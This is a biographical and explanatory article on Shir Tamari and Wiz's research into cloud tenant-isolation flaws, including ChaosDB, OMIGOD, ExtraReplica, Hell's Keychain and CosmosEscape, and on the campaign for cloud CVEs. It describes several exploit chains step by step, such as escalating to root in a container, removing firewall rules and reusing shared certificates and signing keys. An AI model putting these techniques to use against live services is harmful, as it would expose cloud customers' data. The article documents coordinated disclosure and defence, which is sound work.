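# Shir Tamari: Wiz's head of research and the team's work on cloud and AI infrastructure

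## Who is Shir Tamari, and what does the Wiz research team do?

Shir Tamari is a security researcher who has led the research team at Wiz, which sells cloud security software. The team looks for flaws in cloud services from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other providers, reports them to the provider and then publishes them. Its best-known early findings, from 2021, are ChaosDB and OMIGOD, two sets of flaws in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The team later also studied services that store and run AI models.

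The work matters because many organisations rely on a few cloud providers. A flaw in one provider's service can expose thousands of companies at once, and often none of them can fix it. Tamari told the cloud economist Corey Quinn that when providers introduce bugs to a service, "it affects all of their customers" (*Find, Fix and Eliminate Cloud Vulnerabilities with Shir Tamari and Company*, an interview on the podcast Screaming in the Cloud).

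### Tenants, duties and disclosure

A cloud provider runs large data centres and rents out computing time, storage and ready-made services such as databases. Renting is cheap partly because customers, called *tenants*, share the same computers and software. Two rival banks, for example, may keep their records on the same physical machine without knowing it.

*Tenant isolation* is the set of barriers that stop one tenant from reaching another tenant's data or programs. Most of these barriers are software, such as secret keys, network rules and the separation between running programs, and software has bugs. A *cross-tenant vulnerability* is a flaw in the provider's service that lets one tenant reach another's data, even if the victim configured everything correctly.

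That last condition upsets the usual division of labour between cloud provider and customer, which the industry calls shared responsibility. The provider secures the buildings, the machines and the software that runs the service. The customer secures whatever it puts there, including the settings that control who can see it. Quinn's example of a customer's failure was a company that leaves its Amazon storage open to the public and loses its data, for which nobody can fairly blame Amazon. The Wiz findings struck Quinn because a customer could have done everything right and still have had its data exposed.

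Tamari has written about the same gap in a post listed on Wiz's *Shir Tamari* page, which collects his articles for the company blog. The post begins with the time before the cloud, when users were fully responsible for security, and says researchers keep finding issues that "do not fit the current model". In a cross-tenant flaw, customers lose data because of the provider's mistake, and they usually cannot inspect the faulty part, let alone fix it.

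When Quinn asked him directly, Tamari said that moving to the cloud would be the safer choice for most organisations. Providers employ good security teams, who will most likely patch a flaw faster than a company would patch its own machines. Once the provider has fixed a central service, every tenant has the fix. Customers also get a single interface for seeing and controlling all their servers, whereas a private data centre tends to hold a jumble of products from many vendors. He made an exception for very small private installations. Wiz makes its money from cloud users, so Tamari had a stake in this answer, but the argument about central fixes does not depend on who makes it.

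Researchers who find a flaw usually practise *coordinated disclosure*, which means reporting it privately to the vendor and publishing it once a fix is ready. Publishing at once would show attackers how to exploit the flaw while it is still open, but staying silent would leave customers unaware that their data had been at risk. Many vendors encourage private reports through bug bounty programmes, which pay researchers for what they find. According to Tamari, most cloud providers run one, and the programmes offer "safe harbor", an assurance that the company will not pursue researchers who keep to its rules.

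Coordinated disclosure developed for software that customers install themselves. Vendors of that software have to announce a fix, because otherwise nobody would install it. A cloud provider can fix its own service without telling anyone. Tamari's later campaign for more openness is based on this difference.

### Before Wiz

Little is public about Tamari's earlier life, and most of it comes from speaker biographies a few lines long. In April 2023 Tamari was a guest on *Adventures of Alice & Bob*, a podcast from Merchants Media and the security company BeyondTrust. According to BeyondTrust's episode summary, Tamari "conquered" more than 700 servers as a child in Israel. The servers ran Counter-Strike 1.6, an online shooting game whose players hosted many of its servers themselves. The summary includes no age, year or method, and the story rests on Tamari's own account.

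Only slightly more information is available about Tamari's career. InfoconDB's *Shir Tamari*, an entry in a database of security conference talks, describes a specialist in "vulnerability research and practical hacking" who had consulted for several security companies in research, development and product. The entry doesn't include the companies' names or any dates. Tamari told Quinn that he and his colleagues had been hunting vulnerabilities for ten years or more, which would put the start around 2011.

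InfoconDB also lists Tamari as a member of 5BC, a team that competes in capture-the-flag hacking contests. The organisers build systems with deliberate weaknesses and hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind each one. A team scores points by breaking in and submitting the flag. The contests are legal practice for the work Tamari went on to do, but contestants know that a way in exists, whereas a researcher examining a live cloud service may spend weeks on a part that has no flaw.

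Tamari joined Wiz around the end of 2020, when the company was less than a year old. His start date has not been published, but this estimate follows from his interview with Quinn, in which he said he had been with the company "for the past year". Screaming in the Cloud released the episode on 19 January 2022, but the interview took place in 2021, since Quinn recalled how the team had "burst onto the scene earlier this year" with its Azure findings. Two colleagues also took part. Nir Ohfeld had been at Wiz for about a year, and Sagi Tzadik for six months.

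### Founders, heads and titles

Assaf Rappaport, Yinon Costica, Roy Reznik and Ami Luttwak founded Wiz in January 2020, according to the encyclopedia article *Wiz, Inc*; Tamari was not a founder. Globes' *Israel Tax Authority demands NIS 12b more from Wiz founders* (2026) lists the same four under its photograph of the founders. They had previously worked together at Adallom, a cloud security company that Microsoft bought in 2015. Luttwak then became chief technology officer of Microsoft's Cloud Security Group, so he knew Azure's defences from the inside years before Wiz researchers began to break them.

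Tamari joined early enough to have helped build the research team, but it is unclear whether he co-founded it. InfoconDB and Screaming in the Cloud both introduce him as head of research, and neither credits him with founding the team.

Luttwak has held nearly the same title as Tamari, "head of research". The Cloud Security Alliance's *Ami Luttwak*, a profile on the industry association's site, calls him "Chief Technology Officer, Head of Wiz Research, & Co-Founder" and says that he leads the team. Most likely, Luttwak was responsible for research as an executive while Tamari ran the team's work, but Wiz has not published an organisation chart that would confirm this.

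Tamari's title stayed much the same for over two years. Wiz's announcement of *Cloudy with a chance of vulnerabilities*, an online seminar on 12 January 2023, called him "Head of Research at Wiz", as did the BeyondTrust podcast that April. The latest dated description is from 4 April 2024, when Wiz's podcast Crying Out Cloud described him as "head of the research team at Wiz" in an episode on the risks of AI services.

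Wiz's current team page, which is undated, lists 45 people. Seven of them, including Tamari, Ohfeld and Tzadik, are labelled "Vulnerability Research", and none of the seven is marked as head. Other people now also lead parts of the research. Alon Schindel is Vice President of AI & Threat Research and leads the group responsible for detection, cloud risks, threat intelligence and AI research, according to the biography published with his *A Framework for AI Threat Readiness*. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, describes Gal Nagli as Head of Offensive Security. In 2021 the head of research led what Tamari called "a very small group". The team page now lists eight specialities, including vulnerability research, incident response and data security.

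### Two duties

Tamari told Quinn that the team has two responsibilities. The first is to find risks in customers' cloud environments, such as unsafe settings or software with known security flaws, and to build what the researchers learn into the product. Wiz's software scans customers' cloud accounts, and the research gives it new patterns to look for. The second, which Tamari called community research, is to look for unknown flaws in public products and in cloud platforms themselves, and to share them first with the provider and then with everyone else.

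Tamari's blog posts cover both risky customer settings and flaws in cloud services themselves. One reports that 82% of companies unknowingly use settings that give outside vendors access to all their cloud data. Another describes ExtraReplica, a flaw in a Microsoft database service that let one account reach another's data.

Patents give some outside evidence that the research reaches the product. Patent Leaderboard's *Shir Tamari* page lists seven patents that Wiz obtained in 2025 with Tamari among the inventors. They include methods for spotting security risks in AI models, detecting the misuse of cloud identities, and working out whether a program ever reaches a given piece of code. A patent can take years to issue, so the dates are weak evidence of what Tamari was doing in 2025.

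In practice the two duties overlap. ChaosDB began as product work: Tzadik told Quinn that the researchers were studying Cosmos DB, a Microsoft database service, for mistakes customers might make when setting it up. They switched on one feature after another, and one appeared to contain a mistake that might be Microsoft's. Tamari said they had found ChaosDB "by mistake". Afterwards the team began to search the providers' infrastructure on purpose.

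### How the team picks its targets

The team's choice of Cosmos DB was less accidental than its discovery there. The researchers used Wiz's own product to see which cloud services were most common, and Tamari said they combined this with what the product managers knew about customers' needs. Tzadik said many of Wiz's Azure customers ran Cosmos DB in production, the systems that run their actual business. The team found OMIGOD in a similar way, after noticing one piece of software on a surprisingly large number of Azure machines and examining it more closely. Ohfeld, laughing, called this "popularity-guided research".

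This is a sensible use of a small team's time, because a flaw in the most widely used services can do the most harm, and a check for it helps the most customers. But a service with few users may go unexamined, however badly it is built. The approach also makes the published findings a poor guide to which cloud is safest. Wiz's famous discoveries of 2021 were in Azure, but the team had chosen to examine the services its customers used. Tamari told Quinn that the team had also reported several flaws to Google and Amazon. Some of those in Amazon's cloud crossed from one customer's account to another's, though he judged them much less severe than ChaosDB.

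Tamari said the researchers also wanted "big targets" because they enjoyed hard problems, and that a cloud provider's infrastructure was about as hard a problem as they could find.

### Publicity, money and Google

Quinn asked whether flaws of this kind were new or just newly public. Tamari said there had been a few earlier cases, mostly found by independent researchers, but he did not think any had had as much impact as ChaosDB. Independent researchers also lacked Wiz's backing. "We have a funding, we have the marketing division," he said, and the marketers made sure that reporters covered a big story. He thought independent researchers usually cared more about the bounty than about what happened afterwards, and that they told other researchers, a small audience compared with everyone in IT.

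Tamari gave no figures for any of this, and the remark about bounties is a broad judgement of people who were in some sense competitors. The admission about marketing is easier to believe because it goes against Tamari's own interest. If press coverage depends partly on a publicity budget, a flaw's fame is weak evidence of its seriousness, and some serious flaws found by people without a budget will have gone almost unnoticed.

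Quinn said Wiz had raised $600 million in little more than a year of operating publicly, and Tamari put its staff at over 200. Quinn called the research "spectacularly effective marketing", among other things, and Tamari replied that the researchers were a well-known but very small part of the company. Still, a security firm benefits when its discoveries sound alarming, and catchy names like ChaosDB help the news spread. Such names can even lead people to credit the wrong company. Quinn listed Azurescape, another Azure flaw, among Wiz's discoveries, and Tamari corrected him, saying that a researcher at Palo Alto Networks, a rival company, had found it.

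Wiz now belongs to Google, one of the companies whose clouds it examines. Rappaport at first turned down Google's offer of $23 billion, as Fortune reported, but later agreed to sell for $32 billion, and the purchase closed in March 2026. Google announced that Wiz would join Google Cloud, keep its brand and continue to support customers who use other clouds. That commitment is about the product, while the team's community research is now in a harder position, because it has to report flaws in its owner's cloud and the flaws it publishes in Azure or Amazon's cloud embarrass its owner's competitors.

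## What did ChaosDB and OMIGOD show about the cloud?

ChaosDB and OMIGOD became public within three weeks of each other, but they put customers at risk in different ways. ChaosDB broke tenant isolation in a database service that Microsoft ran. OMIGOD was a set of flaws in a Microsoft program on machines that customers rented. Most customers did not know the program was there.

### A database with a notebook attached

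Azure Cosmos DB is a database service where customers store their data while Microsoft runs the computers and handles security updates. Its customers included Exxon Mobil, Coca-Cola and Citrix, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Cloud Databases Vulnerable for Years, Firm Says* (Mehrotra, 2021). The pharmacy chain Walgreens relied on it for transactions covering more than six million prescriptions a day. Every Cosmos DB account has a *primary key*, a secret that lets anyone who has it read, change or delete everything in the account.

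In 2019 Microsoft added Jupyter Notebook, an open-source tool for documents that mix text, charts and working code, to its Cosmos DB database service. Customers could type a few lines of code to see their data as a graph, so Microsoft's computers had to run whatever code a customer typed. At first, customers had to turn the notebook on themselves. From February 2021, it was on by default for every new account and turned off automatically if nobody used it for three days, according to *ChaosDB*, the Wiz blog post that announced the flaw.

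Ohfeld and Tzadik discovered ChaosDB while looking for customers' setup mistakes. Ohfeld said on *Follow The Rabbit*, an episode of the podcast The Hacker Mind about the discovery, that they were trying to set up the least secure Cosmos DB account possible. They then came across the notebook by accident and could not resist exploring it, because it let them run their own code. From there they worked deliberately for about a week, with no fixed goal, following one oddity to the next.

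### How the barriers failed

Microsoft ran each notebook in a *container*, a packaged program that runs partly walled off from others on the same machine. Code inside it was supposed to run with few rights. According to *ChaosDB explained*, Wiz's technical account by Ohfeld and Tzadik, this restriction worked for Python but failed for another of the notebook's programming languages. Each language had its own helper program, and the helper for this one ran as *root*, the account with full control of a system. This allowed *privilege escalation*, which means gaining more rights than one was given, but at this point the researchers controlled only their own container.

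Microsoft used firewall rules to block the container from reaching several internal Microsoft addresses. But it had put the rules inside the container, where root could delete them, and the researchers did. Tzadik thought it was a poor assumption that nobody inside would become root, because privilege escalation flaws turn up often, and he said the rules belonged outside the container. The researchers had also used the rules to decide where to look, reasoning that any address the developers had tried to block was worth investigating.

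One of those addresses led to an internal service that gives Azure machines their settings and secrets. The service responded as if the request had come from the Microsoft machine running the container. The researchers expected a couple of certificates, which are digital credentials that can prove an identity to another system or unlock encrypted data. They received 25, along with the private keys needed to use them.

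One certificate let them into the system that managed Cosmos DB for that region. The system listed more than 500 Cosmos DB instances, including other customers', and held their encrypted primary keys. Another of the 25 certificates decrypted the keys. Ohfeld had expected it to work only for the researchers' own account, but tenant isolation failed because Microsoft had used the same certificate for every tenant in the list. Separate encryption for each tenant would probably have limited the damage even after the researchers had got past the container's defences.

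The researchers also used one certificate to log in over the internet from Israel to more than 100 management systems in several regions. Closing the notebook would not have shut out someone who had already copied the certificates, so Microsoft had to revoke those too.

Tamari told Screaming in the Cloud that the team had expected Microsoft to email asking it to stop, but no email came. Wiz's *How we broke the cloud with two lines of code* (2021), a summary of the team's later conference talk, says the researchers had used only six of the 25 secrets and believed they could nearly have taken over the whole service. They stopped there because they were uncomfortable with that much power.

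### What customers could and could not do

Customers could not have fixed any of these barriers, because Microsoft had set the helper program's privileges, placed the firewall rules and issued the certificates. A customer might not even have known the notebook existed. An attacker could have taken the primary key during an account's first three days, before the unused notebook shut down automatically, and the key would have kept working afterwards.

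Wiz's conclusion that "everyone was vulnerable by default" slightly overstates the problem. Microsoft told customers, in a notice that appears on Wiz's *ChaosDB* website, that some accounts had a firewall or a private network as extra protection. According to the website's answers to common questions, an attacker could still steal the key to such a database but could not use it to reach the data from the internet. Wiz's list of accounts at risk also left out those created before February 2021 whose owners had never used the notebook.

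### Who needed a warning?

Ohfeld and Tzadik first gained access to other customers' accounts on 9 August 2021, and Wiz reported the flaw on 12 August. By 14 August Microsoft had switched off the notebook for everyone. On 17 August it awarded Wiz $40,000, which Tzadik said was the largest bounty Azure offered at the time. Microsoft emailed affected customers on 26 August. Wiz went public the same day, according to the *ChaosDB* website and CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2021-045* (2021), though *ChaosDB explained* gives the date as 25 August. Wiz held back the technical details at Microsoft's request and presented them at the Black Hat Europe security conference later that year.

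*Microsoft warns thousands of cloud customers of exposed databases* (Menn, 2021), a Reuters report, said that customers still had to replace their primary keys because Microsoft could not do it by itself. Tzadik explained that a new key would have broken every program that still used the old one. A customer might have copied the key into many programs, some in other companies' clouds, and would have to find them all.

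Mehrotra reported that Microsoft had warned at least 3,300 customers. Wiz said this was over 30% of Cosmos DB customers, which would imply a total of about 11,000. Microsoft had chosen the customers whose keys were exposed during the researchers' week of work. Wiz thought the flaw had probably put most Cosmos DB customers at risk, since it had been open for months, perhaps since mid-2019. But Microsoft told SecurityWeek that only the customers it had notified were potentially affected.

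Microsoft counted the keys that Wiz could have seen in August, while Wiz estimated how many keys an earlier attacker could have taken. Customers deciding whether to replace a key needed Wiz's estimate. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) urged every Cosmos DB user to change keys, according to TechRadar's *CISA urges all Microsoft Cosmos DB users to update passwords now*.

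Microsoft's narrower count is right only if nobody else found the flaw first. On 27 August 2021, Microsoft said in its *Update on the vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* that its investigation indicated neither outsiders nor security researchers had accessed customer data because of the flaw. This is consistent with Wiz's claim to have "hacked" thousands of databases if the researchers took the keys without opening the data. Tzadik said they deleted what they had collected right after reporting the flaw.

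It is harder to judge whether the investigation could have detected an earlier intruder. Quinn observed that a company can truthfully report "no evidence" whether it has searched complete records or kept hardly any. Tamari did not know which applied to Microsoft. Recording every request to a large service is expensive, so a provider has to decide what to log and how long to keep it. Microsoft told the team that it had searched its logs and found nothing, but did not describe the logs. Tzadik also said that an intruder could have made changes that looked like the customer's own in the records. Wiz said on its website that it did not know whether anyone had exploited ChaosDB.

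The researchers still highly praised Microsoft's security team, and Tzadik called its response the best they had received from any vendor. They were less happy with what Microsoft told the public. Tamari said the company had not planned to publish a blog post and did so only after the story drew a lot of attention.

### OMIGOD: software that customers did not know they had

On 14 September 2021 Wiz and Microsoft disclosed four flaws in Open Management Infrastructure (OMI), an open-source program sponsored by Microsoft. OMI is a small background program, or agent, that collects statistics from Linux and Unix machines and keeps their settings consistent. Wiz named the flaws OMIGOD after the researchers' reaction.

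Azure customers can rent virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software on Microsoft's hardware. The customer controls what runs on the machine and is normally responsible for updating it. But Azure installed OMI on Linux machines whenever a customer turned on certain services, according to Wiz's *"Secret" Agent Exposes Azure Customers To Unauthorized Code Execution* (2021). Customers agreed to log collection, for example, without knowing that this added an agent with root rights. Wiz's technical post, *OMIGOD*, adds that Azure's web portal did not mention OMI.

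Each flaw received a *CVE*, a public identifier for a known software vulnerability. Three of them, CVE-2021-38645, CVE-2021-38648 and CVE-2021-38649, let someone who already had limited access to a machine escalate their privileges. The most severe, CVE-2021-38647, scored 9.8 out of 10 and allowed *remote code execution*, meaning an attacker could run their own program on someone else's computer over a network. OMI first treated each request as coming from root and was supposed to switch to the real user after a login check. Because of a coding mistake, some requests skipped the check and kept root's rights. Wiz noted that a safer starting value alone would have fixed the flaw.

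Wiz found that over 65% of a small sample of Azure tenants were at risk without knowing it, and estimated that OMIGOD affected thousands of customers and millions of machines. Such a small sample is weak evidence about Azure as a whole. The 65% also covers all four flaws, while the remote one, rated 9.8 for severity, threatened only machines that accepted OMI's management requests over a network. Most Azure services that used OMI did not allow this, so the share of tenants exposed to the remote flaw was probably much smaller.

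An attacker using OMIGOD had to reach each vulnerable machine separately, and taking over one did not break any barrier between tenants or open a central store of other customers' keys. The problem was shared responsibility, because customers cannot update a program they have never heard of. Wiz asked whether updating the agent was the job of the user, who did not know about it, or of the provider, which had installed it. Amazon's and Google's clouds also install agents of this kind, so the question applies to them too.

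### A slow patch and a fast attack

Wiz had reported the four flaws on 1 June 2021, and Microsoft confirmed them in July. On 12 August, the day Microsoft received the ChaosDB report, a change labelled "Enhanced Security" in OMI's public code fixed all four, but Microsoft did not release the repaired version until 8 September. For almost a month, anyone who compared the old and new code could have worked out how to exploit the flaws, while customers had no official update to install. Open-source projects normally change their code in public, but releasing the update the same day would have prevented most of this exposure.

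Soon after publication, Wiz found that Microsoft's first repair instructions did not work, because Azure's Linux machines were not set up to download from the place where Microsoft had put the fix. Microsoft corrected the instructions that afternoon, but a day later Azure was still installing the vulnerable version on new machines. Microsoft then said it would update six affected services itself and left customers to update seven others, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Azure users will have to patch these worrying security flaws*. In *Microsoft Releases Security Update for Azure Linux Open Management Infrastructure* (2021), CISA told organisations to install the manual updates as they appeared and to restrict outside access to OMI in the meantime.

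By 17 September attackers were trying to exploit the remote flaw. Some were adding machines to Mirai, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that floods websites with traffic. Others wanted to install cryptominers, which use a victim's computing power to earn cryptocurrency. Security Magazine's *Mirai botnet starts exploiting OMIGOD security flaw* reported that two security firms saw the number of servers scanning for vulnerable machines grow from ten to more than 100. McDonald, Rodriguez and Prakash, writing for Microsoft, described several attempts, which ranged from simply checking what was on a machine to installing a miner. Scans and attempts do not show how many machines attackers took over.

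The attacks took off hours after a security firm published a working exploit, according to The Record's *DDoS botnets, cryptominers target Azure systems after OMIGOD exploit goes public* (2021). The timing makes the exploit the most likely trigger, although Wiz's technical post had also explained the flaws in detail. Microsoft had blocked the ChaosDB attack before anyone published, so Wiz could withhold the method for months. Customers had to fix the OMIGOD flaws themselves, so they had to be told about them, which also alerted attackers. Keeping quiet would not have been safe either, because the repaired code was already public. Publication would have harmed customers less if automatic updates had been ready that day.

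### One fix or thousands

Microsoft finished its automatic updates by 30 September, more than two weeks after publication, according to the revision history in its *Additional Guidance Regarding OMI Vulnerabilities within Azure VM Management Extensions* (2021). Customers who had installed OMI separately or ran it in their own data centres still had to download the new version themselves, so a forgotten machine could stay vulnerable for years.

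ChaosDB supported Tamari's argument for central fixes better, because Microsoft could switch off the notebook for every customer at once. Microsoft also later fixed a separate, much less serious flaw in the same notebook centrally. It patched the flaw worldwide two days after receiving the report, and customers didn't have to do anything (Microsoft, 2022).

The central control that lets a cloud provider fix a flaw for every customer also means that one mistake can expose many of them at once. CosmosEscape, which Wiz published in July 2026, could have compromised every database in Cosmos DB, according to SC Media's *Critical Azure Cosmos DB flaw risked cross-tenant compromise*. Microsoft closed ChaosDB for everyone in two days, but that fix didn't undo any earlier theft, because a stolen primary key would have kept working until the customer replaced it.

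## What method and demands followed, and did the cloud become safer?

Tamari told Screaming in the Cloud that after the team found ChaosDB by accident, it set out to find flaws in the providers' own infrastructure, not only those confined to a single customer's account.

### Amazon's risky default

Tamari had already worked on the barriers between tenants. At the Black Hat USA conference in August 2021, he and Luttwak presented flaws they had found in Amazon's cloud in late 2020. Some Amazon services need a customer's permission to read or store files for them. According to Wiz's *Security industry call to action* (2021), the default permission Amazon supplied was too broad. It let the service access the customer's storage no matter which tenant made the request, so another tenant could use the service to read the customer's files or add new ones.

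Amazon corrected the default for new users. Changing existing customers' settings might have broken their systems, so Amazon emailed them instead. Five months later, about 90% of the storage connected to one of the services still had the unsafe setting, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Call for 'CVE' Approach for Cloud Vulnerabilities* (2021). An Amazon spokesperson said these were configuration choices and not vulnerabilities. Customers could have changed the setting, but Amazon had written it, and it is hard to believe that everyone who kept it had weighed the risk.

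At the same conference, the pair described a flaw in hosted DNS services, which translate website names into network addresses. The flaw let one customer receive some of the traffic that other organisations' computers sent.

### Looking for another ChaosDB

After presenting ChaosDB at Black Hat Europe in November 2021, the researchers wondered whether other Azure services had the same weakness. In a Wiz post, Tamari, Ronen Shustin, Ohfeld and Tzadik explained how they chose a target. They wanted a popular service that held sensitive data and gave each customer a machine inside the provider's internal network. They also needed to be able to run their own code on that machine, through either a normal feature or a flaw. A flaw was more promising, because developers who do not expect customers to run code on a machine are less likely to have secured its surroundings.

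Once their code was running, the researchers checked which networks, passwords and internal services the machine could reach. Then they tested whether any of these gave access to other tenants. The seriousness of a finding depends largely on this, since taking over a machine that serves only the attacker's own database does little harm to anyone else.

This search led them to PostgreSQL, a free database program that most cloud providers offer as a service. PostgreSQL is older than the cloud and was designed for an administrator who is allowed to do everything. Providers wanted to give customers some of those powers, but not the ones that would let them take over the machine. PostgreSQL had no setting for this, so the providers changed the software.

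Many cloud vendors had made the same changes to PostgreSQL, so they were potentially vulnerable in the same way, Tamari told The Daily Swig in *Multiple cloud vendors impacted by PostgreSQL vulnerability that exposed enterprise databases*. The team worked with more than a dozen vendors to check for the flaws and fix them. Wiz reported in *The cloud has an isolation problem* that the same attack code worked against several providers, although each had written its own version of the changes.

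### ExtraReplica and a comparison with Google

In Azure, the search led the researchers to ExtraReplica. They used a bug in Microsoft's changes to run commands on the machine behind their own database. From there they could connect to other customers' databases over Microsoft's internal network, even if a customer had set the firewall to block all connections.

The researchers still had to log in. Azure used a special account to copy whole databases, for example to keep a spare in case one failed, and this account accepted a digital certificate as proof of identity. Microsoft checked only the beginning of the name on the certificate, so the researchers could obtain one that passed.

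The researchers showed the attack worked on a second account of their own. So when Tamari told The Daily Swig that the team had "gained full read access to the databases of other customers," he seems to have been describing what the flaw allowed, not what the team read. Microsoft also said nobody had used the flaw to access customer data.

Wiz reported ExtraReplica on 11 January 2022, and Microsoft closed the route between tenants within 48 hours. Microsoft finished the remaining fixes on 25 February, according to its *Azure Database for PostgreSQL Flexible Server Privilege Escalation and Remote Code Execution* (2022). The flaw affected every PostgreSQL Flexible Server database with public network access, which was the default. Microsoft did not tell Wiz how many there were.

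A similar flaw did much less damage at Google. The researchers broke out of their container and took full control of the underlying machine, but Wiz reported no access to other tenants and credited Google's stricter isolation. Google's security team noticed the researchers soon after they broke out, and the researchers then reported what they had found. The comparison may therefore make Google look slightly better than it should, although detecting intruders is also part of a good defence.

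### Hell's Keychain

Wiz's researchers began studying IBM's PostgreSQL service on 19 April 2022, and the next day IBM's security staff asked them to stop. IBM let them continue in July, and they completed the attack that Wiz's *Hell's Keychain* describes.

The researchers chained together three secrets that they should not have been able to reach. A credential on their own database's machine gave them access to the system that managed IBM's containers. There they found a password for IBM's store of container images, the templates for new containers. The images included a record of old build commands, which contained a login for IBM's internal build servers.

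The researchers could use the login because IBM had left a network route open from customers' databases to those servers. They created a few files on the servers to prove that an attacker could have altered software that IBM installed on every customer's PostgreSQL database. That would have been a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches its victims through a supplier they trust. IBM fixed all the flaws by 3 September 2022 and said it had no indication that anyone else had exploited them. Goldman (2022) reported the finding that December in *Researchers Find Supply Chain Vulnerability in IBM Cloud*.

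IBM's statement is more credible because IBM had caught the researchers quickly. During ChaosDB, by contrast, nobody at Microsoft told the team to stop.

### PEACH: a checklist for isolation

After Hell's Keychain, Wiz published PEACH, a framework for reviewing how well a cloud service separates its tenants. Wiz had found that providers had no common terms for the barriers between tenants and no agreed minimum standard, which made it hard for customers to compare providers.

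A review starts with the parts of a service that customers use directly. The reviewer asks how complex each part is, since complexity makes flaws more likely, and whether tenants share it or each have their own copy. The reviewer then identifies the barriers around each part and judges their strength by five factors, whose initials spell PEACH. The table combines the definitions from Wiz's PEACH website with the weaknesses that Wiz's *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications* identifies in ChaosDB.

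| Factor | What the provider should ensure | What went wrong in ChaosDB |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Tenants and machines have as few rights as possible | A tenant's machine had access to a shared administrator certificate |
| Encryption | Each tenant's data has its own key | One shared key protected many tenants' secrets |
| Authentication | Each tenant uses its own validated key to communicate with the management system | The service did not validate a certificate |
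| Connectivity | Machines cannot connect to each other unless the tenants involved agree | Network rules applied only inside the container |
| Hygiene | No unneeded secrets, software or logs lie around | A tenant could reach unrelated certificates and keys |

A provider that finds a weakness can limit what customers can do, strengthen the barriers, or give each tenant or region its own copy of a shared part. Extra copies cost money, and the PEACH framework takes budgets into account. ChaosDB fails on all five factors, as expected, since Wiz based PEACH partly on it. Specialists from Google, Netflix, IBM Cloud and other companies commented on the framework, and Amazon's cloud division reviewed the longer paper behind it.

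### The case against quiet fixes

Tamari also wanted providers to publish more about the flaws they fixed, above all when customers' data was or might have been at risk, and wanted each flaw to have an identifier like a CVE. In the Screaming in the Cloud interview, Tamari said providers sometimes fixed flaws without announcing them. Tamari did not know how often this happened but inferred from the team's own discoveries that there were many more such cases.

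Luttwak and Tamari first called for a public database of cloud flaws at Black Hat USA. The team repeated the demand in the Wiz post *Security Industry Call-to-Action* and in a talk at Black Hat Europe on 11 November 2021, listed in InfoconDB's entry of the same name (2021).

According to the post, Amazon's warning emails could reach the wrong person or get lost among hundreds of other alerts. The CVEs for OMIGOD did not name the Azure services that installed the faulty program. Microsoft did not make clear how long ChaosDB had been open, so customers could not easily judge their risk. Wiz wanted providers to report every flaw to one public database, with a severity score and instructions for detecting and fixing it.

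MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE system, did not assign CVEs to flaws that were the provider's responsibility, according to Vumetric's *Firms Push for CVE-Like Cloud Bug System* (2022). The reasoning was that customers had nothing to patch. But Scott Piper, a cloud security researcher, thought it was wrong to assume providers could resolve every issue alone, according to SoS-VO's *Firms Push for CVE-Like Cloud Bug System*. ChaosDB supports his view, because Microsoft could fix the flaw but could not replace customers' stolen keys.

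### Doubts and reasons for silence

A veteran cataloguer of software flaws had seen a similar project fail. *Reflections on "CVE Approach for Cloud Vulnerabilities"* (2021), a post on the blog Rants of a deranged squirrel, recalls Cloutage, a public list of cloud hacks, outages and flaws that began in 2010. Its volunteers did not get enough help. Most providers disclosed nothing, and the others might say that only some customers were affected without saying which. The blogger also asked who would maintain a new database, and warned that losing one that companies had come to rely on would be worse than never having it.

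Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) says that cloud companies used to disclose vulnerabilities only when customers had to act, because they assumed that customers needed no other information to stay secure. Some customers still do not want to spend time on notices that require no action.

Fear of bad publicity probably mattered too. Quinn said that when he asked people at other cloud companies about ChaosDB, they worried the story would help those who argued against using the cloud at all, and they were not pleased to see Microsoft embarrassed.

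Tamari thought highly of Microsoft's security response staff and did not accuse them of hiding anything, saying that someone else might be deciding what Microsoft published. Tamari also believed that most organisations were safer in the cloud. That view was compatible with the demand for openness, since a provider can fix flaws quickly and still report them.

### What changed

The campaign started with a Slack channel called Cloud CVE. More than 130 people were soon working on a database, Luttwak said at a conference covered by SC Media. The database opened in June 2022 as the Open Cloud Vulnerability and Security Issue Database.

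Wiz originally wanted providers to report their own flaws, but according to TechTarget, the resulting open database relies on the security community to submit flaws that are already public. It makes known flaws easier to track, but it cannot reveal the unannounced fixes that worried Tamari.

Microsoft went further in June 2024, when it promised to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers didn't need to take any action. It added a filter for customers who wanted to ignore these CVEs. Microsoft cited new CVE rules, which encourage companies to publish any flaw that could cause significant harm. Wiz's campaign may have helped, but Microsoft did not mention Wiz, and there is no direct evidence that the campaign influenced the decision. The promise covers only flaws that Microsoft considers critical.

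Microsoft has since published some very serious CVEs. In September 2026 it disclosed a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10 in Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches CVSS 10.0 Azure AI Foundry Flaw Enabling Unauthorized Privilege Escalation* (2026). Wiz can now issue CVEs itself, as it announced in *Increasing transparency in cloud security*.

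### CosmosEscape

CosmosEscape is a good test of what Microsoft had learned, because it affected the same database service as ChaosDB. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* has six named authors, including Ohfeld, Tzadik and Shustin but not Tamari. An AI system called Atlas helped them.

Google, whose cloud competes with Azure, already owned Wiz when Wiz published the flaw on 30 July 2026. Microsoft confirmed and fixed the flaw, so the finding does not depend on a competitor's claim.

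The researchers used a familiar method on Cosmos DB, which let customers search their data in a query language called Gremlin. Microsoft's software turned each query into program code. Restrictions were supposed to keep that code harmless, but the researchers bypassed them and ran their own code on a gateway, a shared system that ran queries for many customers.

The gateway used a secret signing key to fetch the primary key it needed to open a customer's database. The researchers found that this signing key could fetch the primary key of any Cosmos DB account, in any region. It also gave access to a directory of accounts, which an attacker could have searched for a particular organisation.

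CosmosEscape was more dangerous than ChaosDB. Private networks had protected some customers in 2021, but CosmosEscape got around those network limits because the gateway itself enforced them. Microsoft's own services were also at risk, including Teams and Entra ID, which manages logins.

Wiz reported the flaw on 20 November 2025, and Microsoft blocked that route into the gateway within two days. Removing the signing key took until July 2026, because Microsoft had to redesign how parts of the service proved their identity to each other. The access the key gave was the more serious problem, since any other route into the gateway might have exposed the key again. Microsoft said it had tested for similar routes and found none.

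Microsoft also said it had reviewed its access logs extensively and found no unauthorised activity apart from the researchers' tests. That statement is more specific than the one about ChaosDB, but it leaves out how far back the logs went.

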